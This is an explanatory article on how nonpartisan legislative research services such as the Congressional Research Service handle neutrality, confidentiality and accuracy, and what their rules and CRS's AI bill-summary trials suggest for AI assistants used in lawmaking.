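# Design principles for AI assistants in lawmaking, drawn from nonpartisan legislative research services

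## What do nonpartisan research services do, and why might an AI assistant follow their rules?

A nonpartisan research service is an office of a legislature that answers questions and publishes analysis for members of every party, without favouring any. The United States Congress created one in 1914, and many other parliaments now have one too. These offices have developed rules, often after public disputes, about what analysts may conclude, how to cite sources, what to keep confidential and how to present policy options. Lawmakers and their staff now ask AI systems many of the same questions. Which of these rules the systems should follow depends largely on why each rule was made.

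### Many bills, little time

Legislators vote on far more than they can study. Members of the US Congress that began in January 2025 have introduced more than 14,000 bills, according to Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress (quoted in FedScoop). Brudnick (2006) wrote in *The Congressional Research Service and the American Legislative Process* that a House member could have up to 18 full-time personal staff, while the executive branch had about 2.6 million people. Brudnick argued that if the executive could control what Congress knew, Congress would be formally independent but in practice captive to the executive.

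Advice is not scarce, but most of it comes from someone who wants something. The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) convened a working group, drawn largely from people who run parliamentary services, to set out what a legislator can turn to. In IFLA's *Guidelines for parliamentary research services* they noted that political parties tend to supply the arguments that fit their own position, that governments explain the reasons for their own proposals, and that most lobbyists and civil society groups pursue an agenda. Academics are encouraged to give their own professional opinion, and their work can be hard to connect to the bill at hand. Money for extra political staff often ends up paying for work on the member's re-election. What legislators lack, in the group's view, is a safe place to ask basic questions without anyone judging or lobbying them. (People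 who run research services are not neutral on whether parliaments need research services.)

### One request, from question to reply

The United States addresses this problem through the Congressional Research Service (CRS), an office of about 600 people inside the Library of Congress. CRS keeps the requests it receives confidential, so the case below is invented, but CRS or its users have described the steps in it.

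*The Path Toward a More Modern and Effective Congressional Research Service* (2024) is the Committee on House Administration's record of an April 2023 hearing. In it, Derek Kilmer, then a Democratic representative from Washington State, recalled that CRS analysts had helped his office navigate the federal programmes for earthquakes, tsunamis and floods. Suppose an aide to another coastal member emails CRS to ask which federal programmes would help a small town pay for a tsunami evacuation tower, and whether small towns actually get the money.

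The question goes to an analyst who covers disaster policy. CRS must hire without regard to party, and its staff have spent about 13 years at the Library on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Majority Questions for the Record* (2023). The analyst may call the assistant to narrow the question but will seldom ask what the answer is for. In the record of a later hearing, the Committee on House Administration's *Legislative Proposals to Support Modernizing the Congressional Research Services* (2024), Newlen, then CRS's interim director, explained that analysts ask about the purpose only when it would help the research.

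The analyst then gathers evidence. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has told Congress that its analysts use primary sources wherever they can, double-check every statement of fact, recheck odd-looking data and explain any assumption that matters to the result. The list of programmes is public, but a federal agency may hold unpublished figures on which towns received grants, and trouble getting them can stall the work. Newlen told the 2024 hearing that some agencies had directed CRS to file freedom-of-information requests, had demanded to know which congressional office was asking, or had not replied at all. One regarded CRS analysts as no different from the press. The law at that time required agencies to provide information only when CRS acted for a committee that had authorised the request, so an analyst working for a single member had no formal right to the figures.

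A supervisor reviews the draft, and CRS says its review process has several layers, partly to catch bias. CRS can then reply by confidential memo, email, phone call or in-person briefing. It does not discuss the question or the answer with any other office.

The memo would not tell the member to back more money for towers. CRS makes no recommendations about what lawmakers should do; Brudnick described its purpose as "to inform, not to persuade". CRS can still set out policy options, describing possible courses of action and their likely effects without endorsing any. For instance, Congress might cut the share of the cost that small towns must pay or create a separate fund for them, and the analyst can estimate what each option would cost and which towns would gain.

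### The services

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) calls itself "shared staff" to the members and committees of Congress, which is a fair description of how offices use it. It began in 1914 as a small reference unit, later named the Legislative Reference Service, which mostly found facts and passed on other people's research. Congress renamed it in 1970 and told it to do more analysis of its own. In fiscal 2025, CRS answered more than 76,000 requests, wrote 5,407 bill summaries and published more than 1,100 new reports and other products, according to the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026).

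Two other American bodies have worked on technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform lawmakers. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did this for Congress, which abolished it in the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which mainly audits and evaluates federal programmes, now has a technology assessment team. GAO is also nonpartisan and reports working for 90% of the full committees of Congress, yet it makes more than a thousand new recommendations in a year. So CRS's ban on recommendations is a choice that CRS and Congress have made, not a requirement of being nonpartisan.

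Britain's House of Commons Library does for MPs roughly what CRS does for Congress. It has about 100 researchers in eight subject teams, who answer more than 20,000 requests a year and issue about 50 new or updated publications a month (Dickson, 2025, *The work of Research*). Under the Library's *Editorial policy*, briefings on controversial subjects often include a variety of views, and the authors and the director of research decide the content. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), established in 1989, serves both the Commons and the Lords. It writes short briefings on subjects where the research is new or hard to read. Its staff review the literature, consult experts and interested groups, and send drafts to outside readers before publishing.

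### Five values that pull against each other

Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that CRS promises members work that is nonpartisan, objective, authoritative, confidential and timely.

Nonpartisan describes whom the service works for. Objective means that the analyst follows the evidence to a conclusion, whichever party that conclusion helps. Neutrality is different and narrower. It means reporting the positions in a dispute without judging between them, and CRS's analysts and managers have argued for years over whether the job requires objectivity or neutrality. Authoritative means that the reader can rely on the facts and see where they came from. Confidential means that nobody else learns what an office asked. Aftergood (2015), in *At CRS, Confidentiality is an End in Itself*, accused CRS of taking secrecy to absurd lengths but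 still thought that analysts could hardly support Congress without confidentiality, because it lets an office look at an unpopular idea before committing to a position. Timely means that the answer arrives before the deadline, because the office can't use it after the vote.

Donfried admitted that the values conflict. An office might want a fully cited memo within an hour, but an authoritative memo takes longer than that, and a late memo serves the office as badly as a sloppy one. According to Donfried, CRS calls the staffer, explains that the memo may not be possible, and asks what the member most urgently needs to know. The office then gets a shorter answer without footnotes that is accurate and on time, and the staffer knows from the call what was left out.

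The tsunami request raised a different conflict. When an agency will release its figures only to a named congressional office, the analyst has to choose between getting better evidence and keeping the member's identity confidential.

An AI system complicates the first of these conflicts because it can produce something that looks like the fully cited memo in under a minute, so nobody has to make the phone call. There is still too little time for checking, but readers can no longer tell that from the page.

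### What the AI terms mean

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to a request. It writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, computing at each step which continuations are likely given the preceding text. This process does not involve looking anything up. An assistant is a language model together with the instructions, documents and tools that someone has given it for a job. The provider is the company that makes or runs the model.

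A model answering the question about evacuation towers on its own can draw only on its training text, which ends at some date. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection, fetches documents that seem relevant, such as the current grant rules, and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

Fabrication, which many people call hallucination, is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as real. A model can produce a real grant programme and a plausible made-up one by the same procedure and in the same confident prose, so a reader cannot tell them apart by tone. Retrieval makes such errors rarer but does not end them, since the search may fetch superseded rules and the model may misstate the right ones. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that CRS director Donfried, speaking at a hearing, named outdated information, hallucinations,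 bias and distortion among the risks of AI. Donfried also disclosed there that fewer than 3% of AI-written bill summaries in a CRS trial had met the service's standards.

### Where the comparison holds, and where it fails

The case for borrowing the services' rules is that AI assistants have the same users, who ask the same questions. Staff in both chambers of Congress already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. In *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Bryan Steil, the Republican chair of the Committee on House Administration, described a tool that Representative Keith Self's office had built for itself. It summarises newly introduced bills, outlines the parliamentary considerations, drafts a regulatory impact statement and recommends a strategy for the House floor, all for less than a dollar a run. Most of these tasks would be familiar to a CRS analyst, except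 recommending a strategy. Self's office could ask for one because CRS's rules don't bind a tool that a member's own staff have built.

Rules that serve the reader make sense for an AI assistant too. Whether the help comes from a person or a machine, a staffer about to repeat a figure in a debate needs to know its source, and a member testing an unpopular idea needs confidentiality. But some rules may have developed to protect the research service itself. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter First Branch Forecast, traced CRS's turn towards neutrality to its managers' fear of Congress after the budget cuts of the 1990s. If that history is right, an assistant has less reason to copy CRS's neutrality, though its provider may come to fear losing customers.

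The comparison is weaker when it comes to incentives to be careful. A CRS analyst has a career at stake, since supervisors grade each employee every year on a five-level scale and promotion depends on sustained good work. An analyst who misleads an office may also have to take that office's next call. A model faces no such consequences, and its errors harm the staffer who trusted it, so someone else has to test the assistant and answer for its mistakes. But career pressure also has a drawback that doesn't apply to a model. According to First Branch Forecast, the CRS staff union testified in 2019 that analysts were scaling back ambitious work because they feared how managers would react.

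Review by a colleague is another safeguard that an assistant lacks by default. At the Commons Library, expert staff write and peer-review every publication, even when they have used AI to find information or polish a draft, and the Library accepts full responsibility for the result. A chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked. Some answers from human analysts also go unreviewed. CRS handled more than 57,000 consultations by telephone and email in fiscal 2022, and no supervisor can review a spoken answer before the analyst gives it. On the phone, the analyst relies on knowing the subject and the limits of that knowledge. It is an open question whether anything in an assistant can serve the same purpose.

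CRS works only for Congress, which pays for it and can summon its director. The five AI products that CRS planned to test in fiscal 2027 (ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot) all belong to private companies. Those companies decide how to train their models and when to change them, and the same lawmakers may regulate their business. Newlen (2026), in *Statement of Robert R. Newlen*, told a House subcommittee that the Library was working within the constraints of existing public models. He asked for money to build a platform under the Library's own control, where staff could use confidential data. According to the budget request, this would take about $5.4 million and seven staff, of which CRS would get $1.6 million and five staff. Such a platform would give the Library control of the data and some of the training, but if the underlying model still came from a company,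 it would still reflect that company's earlier choices.

Scale may be the largest difference. CRS's 76,000 requests come to roughly 130 a year for each staff member, and the people who answer them have different blind spots. An analyst who misreads a grant rule misleads one office or the readers of one report, but a model may repeat the same mistake within seconds to every office that asks, in both parties, on the morning of the vote. The same uniformity does allow a test that nobody can run on an analyst. A tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing only the party of the member supposedly asking, and compare the answers.

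## What do legislatures already use AI for, and how well has it worked?

In the CRS trial of AI-written bill summaries, fewer than 3% of the summaries passed. The trial is the closest anyone has come to testing AI against a research service's own standards, but the products CRS tested are now old, and it has disclosed little about how it tested them. Meanwhile, congressional staff have been using AI models, mostly without measuring how well they work.

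### The bill-summary test

Congress.gov, the official website for federal legislation, is meant to carry a short CRS summary of each bill. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* counted twelve analysts writing these summaries. The 5,407 summaries CRS wrote in fiscal 2025 come to about 450 per analyst, or nearly two every working day. The analysts can't keep up, so thousands of bills have no summary or get one too late to be useful.

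The Library of Congress had been considering automating bill summaries for some time. The Committee on House Administration's *AI Flash Reports* (2024), a set of updates on AI in the House, mentioned a Library team experimenting with bill data to generate them. In March 2024 Newlen, then running CRS, told a House subcommittee that CRS was looking at developing five models to write them. According to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*, Newlen hoped to start using the models "soon", so that staff could spend less time on summaries and more on analysis. But Politico had announced AI-written bill summaries for its subscribers that January, and Newlen said that the examples CRS had checked "did not pass the test".

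CRS ran about 1,000 bills through six products built on language models, and its employees reviewed the resulting 3,000 summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration at a hearing on June 25, 2026, that under 3% met the standard for publication.

Accounts of the timing differ. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reported that CRS had tested the six models over two years. First Branch Forecast, drawing on Donfried's written testimony, put the testing in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) and described the products as released over a two-year period. The fiscal 2024 date is more specific and probably right. Donfried does not seem to have named the six products. First Branch Forecast learned only that CRS had used the free versions of popular platforms, and nothing else about the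 method.

Donfried gave part of the reason the job is hard. A bill summary has to explain how the bill would change existing law, which often isn't stated in the bill. For example, an (invented) bill to help the small town that wants a tsunami evacuation tower might consist of one sentence, which strikes "25" from a subsection of an earlier act and inserts "10". A good summary would explain that the bill cuts the share of the cost that small towns must pay from 25% to 10%, but almost none of that is in the bill. The tax scholar George Yin, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026), wrote that a tax bill could be "just a series of snippets" of this kind.

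To summarise such a bill, a model needs the current text of the act being amended, and any version it saw in training may be out of date. If CRS gave the six products only the bill and not the existing law, many of the failures were unavoidable, and a human analyst with only the bill would have failed too.

### Reading the three per cent

Some of the missing details can be worked out from the totals, or at least bounded. The six products wrote 3,000 summaries of 1,000 bills, an average of three per bill, so they can't all have summarised every bill. Fewer than 90 summaries passed. If the passes were spread evenly, every product had a pass rate below 3%. But if one product wrote 500 of the summaries and earned nearly all of the passes, its pass rate could have been almost 18%, while the other five almost never passed. The overall average doesn't show whether the products differed this much,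 which is the first thing anyone choosing between them would want to know.

The four criteria raise a similar problem, because a summary presumably had to satisfy all of them. If a model met each criterion 40% of the time and the criteria were independent, it would meet all four only 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). They are not independent, since a garbled summary will tend to fail several at once. Perhaps nearly every summary was coherent, relevant and objective, but nearly every one contained a factual mistake. Or most may have been accurate but left out something CRS considers essential. Those are very different results for a staffer who only wants to know roughly what a bill does, and CRS has not published the breakdown by criterion.

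There is also no human baseline, because nobody has reported how many of CRS analysts' own first drafts would have passed unedited. The share is surely well above 3%, but CRS has several layers of review because good analysts' first drafts have faults too. The comparison matters because CRS has sometimes described its standard as perfection. In testimony to the House subcommittee that funds the legislative branch, Wilson (2026) recalled Newlen saying eleven days earlier that CRS could not tolerate a single hallucination, and argued that Congress needs a smarter way to judge large technology investments. CRS's caution is understandable, since one invented provision in a published summary would embarrass it, but a standard of no errors is useless for choosing software because no product or analyst can meet it. CRS could instead ask whether analysts using the tool make fewer serious errors,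 or produce more summaries with the same number of serious errors.

A publication standard is also an odd way to judge a first draft, because it doesn't measure how much work the draft still needs. A summary fails whether it has one wrong date, which an analyst might fix in a minute, or misunderstands the bill, which may take longer to fix than starting again. CRS needed to know how many minutes an analyst spends making the machine's draft publishable, compared with writing a summary from scratch. None of the accounts of the hearing includes that number.

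The figure is almost worthless as evidence about the models of late 2026. If the written testimony is right, the newest product in the test was already available in its free version by September 2024. The companies have since replaced their models several times. Current assistants can also look up and read the law that a bill amends before writing, which addresses the difficulty that Donfried described. They may still fall short of what CRS would publish. Finding out would require a new test, which would not be hard to do. Running the same 1,000 bills through a current model is inexpensive, although grading the output is expensive. Outsiders can't repeat the test because they have neither the prompts nor the graded summaries.

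The test is better evidence about 2024, when staff were already pasting bills into free chatbots. CRS would have refused to put its name to most of the summaries they got back.

### What CRS did next

CRS stopped trying to get a finished summary from a single AI request. When Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, asked whether CRS might build its own model, Donfried explained that it had instead listed the separate steps analysts take to produce a summary. The example in the Committee on House Administration's record is choosing which bills to summarize first. An AI tool would flag the bills heading for a floor vote as the ones for the analyst to concentrate on. The written testimony lists seven such uses of AI across the workflow and predicts that they will significantly increase the number of summaries existing staff produce.

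This is a sensible response, and it gives up much less control than automatic summaries would. If the tool ranks a bill too low, the mistake delays the summary but doesn't make it wrong. It is less clear whether the tool will reduce the backlog much, because the majority leader already announces which bills are coming to the floor, and a simple version would mostly repeat that list. Donfried also told the same hearing that CRS mainly needed help with the bills that never reach the floor.

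First Branch Forecast suggests that part of the delay may come from waiting for documents rather than from writing. CRS sometimes waits for the Government Publishing Office to release its copy of a document even when the text is already available elsewhere. This can hold up the work for hours to weeks, and an AI model won't fix it. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, starts from any official copy it can find. First Branch Forecast is not neutral, having campaigned for years to change how CRS works, but its point is easy to check. CRS has apparently never published a description of its bill-summary workflow, so outsiders can't tell which steps take the time.

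Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year, about 1.2% of CRS's budget. Under the Library of Congress budget request, most of that, $1.21 million, would pay five data scientists, one of them a supervisor. The rest would go to AI software ($300,000), cloud hosting ($100,000) and training ($12,000). CRS would use the Library's proposed AI platform to prototype a research assistant, among other things, and the Library says it could share the resulting models with other legislative offices. The Library also plans to release datasets that outsiders could use to train and evaluate models. A public test set might be the most useful part of the request for anyone who wants to know how well these systems read legislation.

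CRS and the Library had reasons to present the 3% figure as they did, since it supported a request for money to build something better and reassured staff that nobody was about to replace them. Newlen had told appropriators in March that without its own platform the Library would be "left behind, as will Congress", according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). These incentives don't mean that the grading was unfair, but they are one more reason to publish the graded summaries.

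CRS's next test, the comparison of five commercial products, will run for 12 months within fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Legis1, a political news and data service. A full result is therefore unlikely before autumn 2027. By then the companies will have changed all five products, so CRS may again report on software that is no longer in use. It could avoid this by testing each new version, as it appears, on the same bills with the same grading guide.

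CRS has had an easier time with tasks other than writing. It deployed six data-analysis models for its staff in fiscal 2025, according to the Library of Congress. One of them summarises public comments on proposed federal regulations and sorts them by whether they support the proposal, oppose it or do neither. CRS also uses AI to write the code behind its graphics, and it has a program, in development since 2011, that finds similar passages in different bills. Analysts and House staff can use it to see, for example, that a new bill repeats most of one from four years ago.

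No accuracy figures are available for these tools either, but their errors matter less. If the comment sorter mislabels a few dozen comments out of 10,000, the totals hardly change, unless the errors all shift them in the same direction. That could happen, because software has trouble with sarcasm and one side of a dispute may use more of it. An analyst can confirm or reject a suggested match between two bills at a glance.

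People disagree about how much AI output to show readers before a person has checked it. First Branch Forecast argued that CRS should release its bill matches with a confidence score for each and let readers judge. It expects that CRS would rather have a human verify every strong match, which would make the tool so slow that it lost most of its value. The argument seems right for matches, because readers can open both bills and compare them. It is weaker for summaries, because people read a summary to avoid reading the bill, and a label of "80% confident" doesn't show which sentence to doubt.

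### In members' offices

Staff in members' offices work under no such standard, and they quickly adopted the models. Current and former staffers told the Washington Examiner that they use ChatGPT and similar tools to summarise reports, put dense text into plain language, convert data into usable formats and do basic research. Such tools are attractive when a huge bill arrives hours before the vote.

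Some legislative uses of AI are fairly safe. Aaron Bean, a Florida Republican, said he asks ChatGPT whenever a speech needs a statistic, such as the unemployment rate in 1978. NOTUS tried the same question for *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant* and got 6.1%, credited to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is correct. But this is about as easy as a research question gets, because the answer is a single published number that hasn't changed in decades and is easy to look up. A member who gets good answers to questions like that may come to trust the same tool on what a bill would do to flood insurance, where the answer is neither fixed nor easy to check.

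In June 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted an amendment summary to the House Rules Committee that contained the words "Claude responded", apparently left over from copying a chatbot's answer. Members who want to amend a bill on the floor usually submit the amendment and a short summary to this committee, which decides which amendments the House will consider. According to FedScoop, Luna replied that "most staff" use AI, which is believable. The leftover words don't show that the summary was wrong, but they suggest that nobody read it attentively before it was submitted. Those words were easy to spot, but the same inattention would have let through a well-written summary that misstated what the amendment did, and colleagues might have relied on it when deciding how to vote.

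Members had mixed feelings about AI at the CRS hearing the next day. Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican, asked an AI during the hearing whether AI should replace CRS and got the answer "probably not". Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, worried that chatbots might give partisan answers. When Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked how AI could help offices reply to constituents faster, Donfried advised them to "go to CRS first", because CRS was not confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis. In the opening statement, the chair of the Committee on House Administration had praised the bill-analysis tool built by Keith Self's office as early proof that AI can help members. As evidence, the chair cited the tool's low cost but didn't say how often its summaries are right.

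The House Office of Legislative Counsel, another nonpartisan office, turns members' policy ideas into bill text for both parties. In August 2026 Politico reported that members were sending it large amounts of poor AI-written draft legislation, which its attorneys had to review and rewrite. TaxProf Blog, relaying the story, noted that this may take longer than drafting from scratch. The evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has published a count of the hours, but it fits the gap in the CRS test. AI can save members time on a draft while adding to the attorneys' work.

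Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, gave the example of a member who wants to help people pay for something. The drafter has to know whether the money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, but a model may simply pick one. For someone in the 22% tax bracket, a $1,000 credit can be worth $1,000 and a $1,000 deduction only $220. A grammatical, well-formatted bill could still offer an ordinary tax credit to the town that wants an evacuation tower, which would get nothing from it because towns don't pay federal income tax.

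The older way of drafting tax law was designed to catch this before anyone wrote the text. Ward Hussey, the chief tax drafter in the House for much of the period after the Second World War, would question the staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he started drafting. The House tax committee abandoned this order in the mid-1990s, when it began to require legislative language before it would consider a proposal. TaxProf Blog suggests that AI drafting may be the end point of this decline, since a staffer can now turn an idea into a bill without an expert. It also suggests that offices could reverse the decline by using the models to discuss policy questions before drafting.

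That second suggestion is more useful for designers. If asked to "write a bill to help coastal towns build evacuation towers", an assistant could first ask who should get the money and whether those recipients pay tax. CRS analysts do something similar when they phone a staffer to narrow a question. Asking would make the assistant slower and occasionally irritating, but Legislative Counsel would receive a policy decision along with the draft, which its attorneys could use even if they still threw the draft away.

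### Parliaments elsewhere

AI may do more for parliaments with poor digital systems than for Congress, which is rich and already has good ones. Wilson (2025) told the Committee on House Administration that many legislatures still only aspire to something like Congress.gov. Fast transcription of debates, better scanning of paper records and automatic summaries have now put such a system within reach. Wilson says some parliaments are using these tools to skip a stage of development, while old systems and slow review hold others back. A parliament that doesn't yet publish its debates should probably judge an imperfect transcript differently than CRS would, since it would otherwise have no published record.

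The available results from other countries mostly concern finding and sorting documents. The archives of the European Parliament offer an assistant called Archibot, built on Anthropic's Claude, which answers questions from about 2.1 million official documents. Anthropic has advertised an 80% cut in the time people spend searching and analysing them. The company sells the model, so this figure is marketing as well as evidence, and it measures speed, not whether researchers find the right documents.

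The British government has published something closer to a measure of quality. Its Incubator for AI, a government engineering team, built a tool called Consult that sorts replies to public consultations by theme, much as CRS's model sorts comments on regulations. In 2025 the team tried it on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked the labels, and the team reported an F1 score of 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme that a person would have marked or marks one that isn't there. If the tool made both kinds of mistake equally often, this score would mean that it found about three-quarters of the right labels and that about a quarter of its own labels were wrong.

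Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a family of text tools called Ulysses. *UlyssesNER-Br* (Albuquerque et al., 2022) tested software for one small part of the work, marking the names of people, organisations and laws in bills and in requests for legislative advice. The best method reached an F1 score of about 0.81 when compared with labels people had made by hand.

The British and Brazilian tools' F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.81 are not directly comparable with CRS's 3%. F1 scores give a tool credit for each correct label, while CRS counted whole summaries, and a single bad sentence could make one fail. The same reliability per item can therefore produce a much lower score for summaries than for labels. If a summary had ten statements, each 80% likely to be correct, and the errors were independent, it would be free of errors only about 11% of the time.

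### The written codes

Two international organisations have published guidance on AI in parliaments, under nearly identical titles. Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze wrote *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (2024) for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad. It has 40 guidelines in six groups, ranging from ethical principles to staff training. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, to which most of the world's national parliaments belong, followed with its own guidelines in December 2024. These read more like advice to managers, and recommend starting with small, low-risk pilots, setting up proper governance and keeping people in charge of decisions.

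Both documents recommend human oversight, transparency, privacy protection and some defence against bias. These recommendations are hard to object to, but they are general because they cover every kind of AI, from transcription to chatbots, in every kind of parliament. A clerk deciding whether an assistant may publish bill summaries needs to know what error rate is acceptable, which errors are serious, who grades the summaries, and how soon to retest after the provider changes the model. The guidelines leave these questions to each parliament. CRS effectively accepts no errors, and most of the other questions have no public answer.

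CRS is also drafting its own principles. According to Legis1, it judges a tool by whether it makes staff more productive and whether it fits CRS's values. These tests can conflict. The quickest way to clear the backlog of bill summaries, for example, would be to publish them unchecked. Unless a set of principles ranks the two tests, analysts will have to choose between them, probably under time pressure.

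Wilson proposed that the House sort tools by risk. Those that need sensitive data about members or constituents would still get a comprehensive review, and the House would remove needless friction for the rest. This would help staff get useful software sooner, and it makes sense for protecting confidential data, but it is a poor guide to errors. The amendment summary with "Claude responded" in it dealt with text on its way to a committee, and a draft bill sent to Legislative Counsel may contain no personal data. Both would look low-risk under a rule based on what goes into the model, but any harm comes from what other people do with the output.

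## Should the assistant reach conclusions or only report what each side says?

When a staffer asks whether a higher top rate of income tax would slow the economy, an honest answer about what the evidence shows will often please one party more than the other. CRS analysts and managers have argued since at least 2004 over whether to give such answers or only report what each side says. An assistant should draw conclusions about evidence and report positions on values without judging them, although it is hard to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

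### How neutrality reached CRS

This question came up in 1945, when CRS was still called the Legislative Reference Service. Fisher (2019), in *Statement by Louis Fisher*, described a hearing that year at which Ernest Griffith, the head of the service, promised Congress studies "without bias and without recommendations". Luther Evans, a senior Library of Congress official, objected that the specialists would also give expert opinions, much as a physician gives a diagnosis. Griffith then agreed that a specialist could offer an opinion, with reasons.

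Louis Fisher, an expert on the separation of powers, joined CRS in 1970 and worked on the physician's model for 33 years. In 1992 GAO estimated that an item veto, which would let the president strike single items from a spending bill, could have saved up to $70 billion over six years. Senator Robert Byrd asked Fisher to check the estimate. Using the same data, Fisher put the saving at $2–3 billion at most, and the head of GAO then conceded it could be close to zero. A strictly neutral memo would have reported that GAO estimated $70 billion and that critics thought this too high. This would have been false balance, because it would have presented the two positions as equally well supported when the evidence favoured one.

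In 2003 Fisher published a journal article criticising how both Congress and the president had decided on war in Iraq. Managers told him that he had violated CRS's policy of "neutrality", a word he had never heard applied to its work. On January 23, 2004, the director, Daniel Mulhollan, warned staff in a statement against "even the appearance that we have our own agenda as an agency". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service*, Mulhollan feared that analysts with known positions would make the other side suspicious of CRS. Fisher answered eight days later in a memo, *CRS Standards for Analysis* (2004). Nobody disputed that CRS must be nonpartisan, he wrote, but if managers stressed neutrality and balance, "there is little room for careful, expert analysis". A library catalogue's summary of the memo mentions earlier guidance that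 analysts should take a position when necessary.

Fisher's record also helps explain why managers were nervous. He testified eleven times against item-veto proposals, and in the 1970s he advised a Senate chairman on how to stop President Nixon from withholding money that Congress had voted to spend. That advice went further than a legal conclusion, such as an opinion that a bill is unconstitutional, because it helped one side beat the other. CRS could offer it openly because the side it helped was Congress itself, but such help is harder to defend when half of Congress supports the president.

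The complaints continued after Mulhollan left. A staff memorandum to the leaders of CRS and the Library, dated January 12, 2018, said that CRS worked as "a neutral compiler of facts and opinions" on some controversial subjects and had avoided a few others almost entirely. In the R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service*, Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst who signed the memorandum, summed up neutral writing as "on the one hand X, on the other hand Y". According to First Branch Forecast, Kosar has also recalled that for a time CRS analysts had orders not to end a report with a section titled "conclusion".

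Thaul (2019), in *Written statement of Susan Thaul*, told Congress on behalf of the staff union that CRS occasionally withdrew a report after complaints. More often, she said, managers overrode an analyst's judgement because they feared a member's objections, and these cases were not publicised. Reports went through at least four stages of review, and reviewers sometimes stopped analysts from synthesising new perspectives and told them to "focus only on what others have said". Some analysts scaled back ambitious work and avoided controversial topics altogether. Nobody has counted these cases, and self-censorship leaves few records. Thaul also blamed tight budgets, wider portfolios and the hiring of more junior staff, so neutrality was not the only reason for thinner analysis.

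The director, Mary Mazanec, did not include neutrality when she listed core values at the same hearing, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service* (2020).

### What the managers feared

The managers had good reasons for caution. A shared research service is useful in an argument because the other side accepts its facts. If Republican offices stop trusting CRS, they will treat its reports as Democratic talking points even when every number is right, and Democratic offices will no longer be able to use them to settle disputes with Republicans.

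The budget was also a worry. In the 1990s Congress cut GAO's budget by 25% and closed the Office of Technology Assessment. CRS itself was then attacked. In 2006 it advised that limiting notice of a surveillance programme to eight members of Congress appeared inconsistent with the law. Pete Hoekstra, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, replied that this work was not free of bias and demanded that the director act immediately (Federation of American Scientists, 2006).

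Kosar thinks the fear is exaggerated, because CRS's budget survived even the cuts of the Gingrich years. According to First Branch Forecast's history, Speaker Gingrich cut CRS's staff by more than 20%. Both accounts could be true, but Kosar's point would not have reassured a manager who had just lost a fifth of the staff. Fisher's counterexample is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which publishes its best estimate knowing that some members will hate it. In 2017, after CBO assessed a bill to repeal Obamacare, some members proposed having think tanks produce the cost estimates instead. CBO survived, but CRS may be more vulnerable, because Congress needs cost estimates to pass a budget and can get by without a CRS report.

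Congress may also not want independent analysis of divisive questions, a possibility that analysts tend not to mention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* raised this question in light of what happened to the Office of Technology Assessment, whose work was generally good.

Companies that provide AI assistants face a commercial version of this problem, because an office that dislikes an answer can switch to another chatbot in minutes. If each party settled on its own assistant, Congress would have no common facts to work from. This is the best argument for neutrality in an assistant, and any rule that lets an assistant reach conclusions has to keep both parties willing to use it.

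### The report on top tax rates

The tax cuts passed under President George W. Bush were due to expire at the end of 2012, and the presidential candidates disagreed about the top tax rates. On September 14 of that year, CRS gave Congress *Taxes and the Economy*, in which Thomas Hungerford (2012), a specialist in public finance, examined whether cuts in the top rates since 1945 were associated with faster economic growth.

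Hungerford compared the top tax rates on income and capital gains with saving, investment, productivity growth and growth in GDP per person. He used simple charts, then regressions, which estimate how two things move together while holding other factors constant. Neither rate had a statistically significant association with any of the four measures. But lower top rates were associated with more concentrated incomes. The share of income going to the top 0.1% of families rose from 4.2% in 1945 to 12.3% in 2007. Hungerford concluded that the top rates seemed to have little or no relation to the size of the economy but might affect how income was divided.

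Democrats liked this and Republicans didn't. Roll Call's *Emails Reveal GOP Concerns About Withdrawn CRS Tax Rate Report* printed some of the correspondence. On September 25 the chief economist for Orrin Hatch, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, told colleagues that Hatch was "not entirely comfortable relying on CRS analyses" of tax policy and the wider economy. The next day an aide to Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, wrote to CRS that partisans were misusing the paper and that it was "so fundamentally flawed that a retraction should be considered". A senior CRS official told a colleague, "Now they are asking for the report to come down." CRS withdrew the paper on September 28 over the objections of its economic team, according to the New York Times account relayed in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Nonpartisan Research Service Pulls Tax Report After GOP Complaints*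 (2012).

Republican staff denied demanding this. Mazanec later wrote that CRS had never withdrawn a report "solely at the direction of a member or staff", which does not rule out that members or staff put considerable pressure on CRS.

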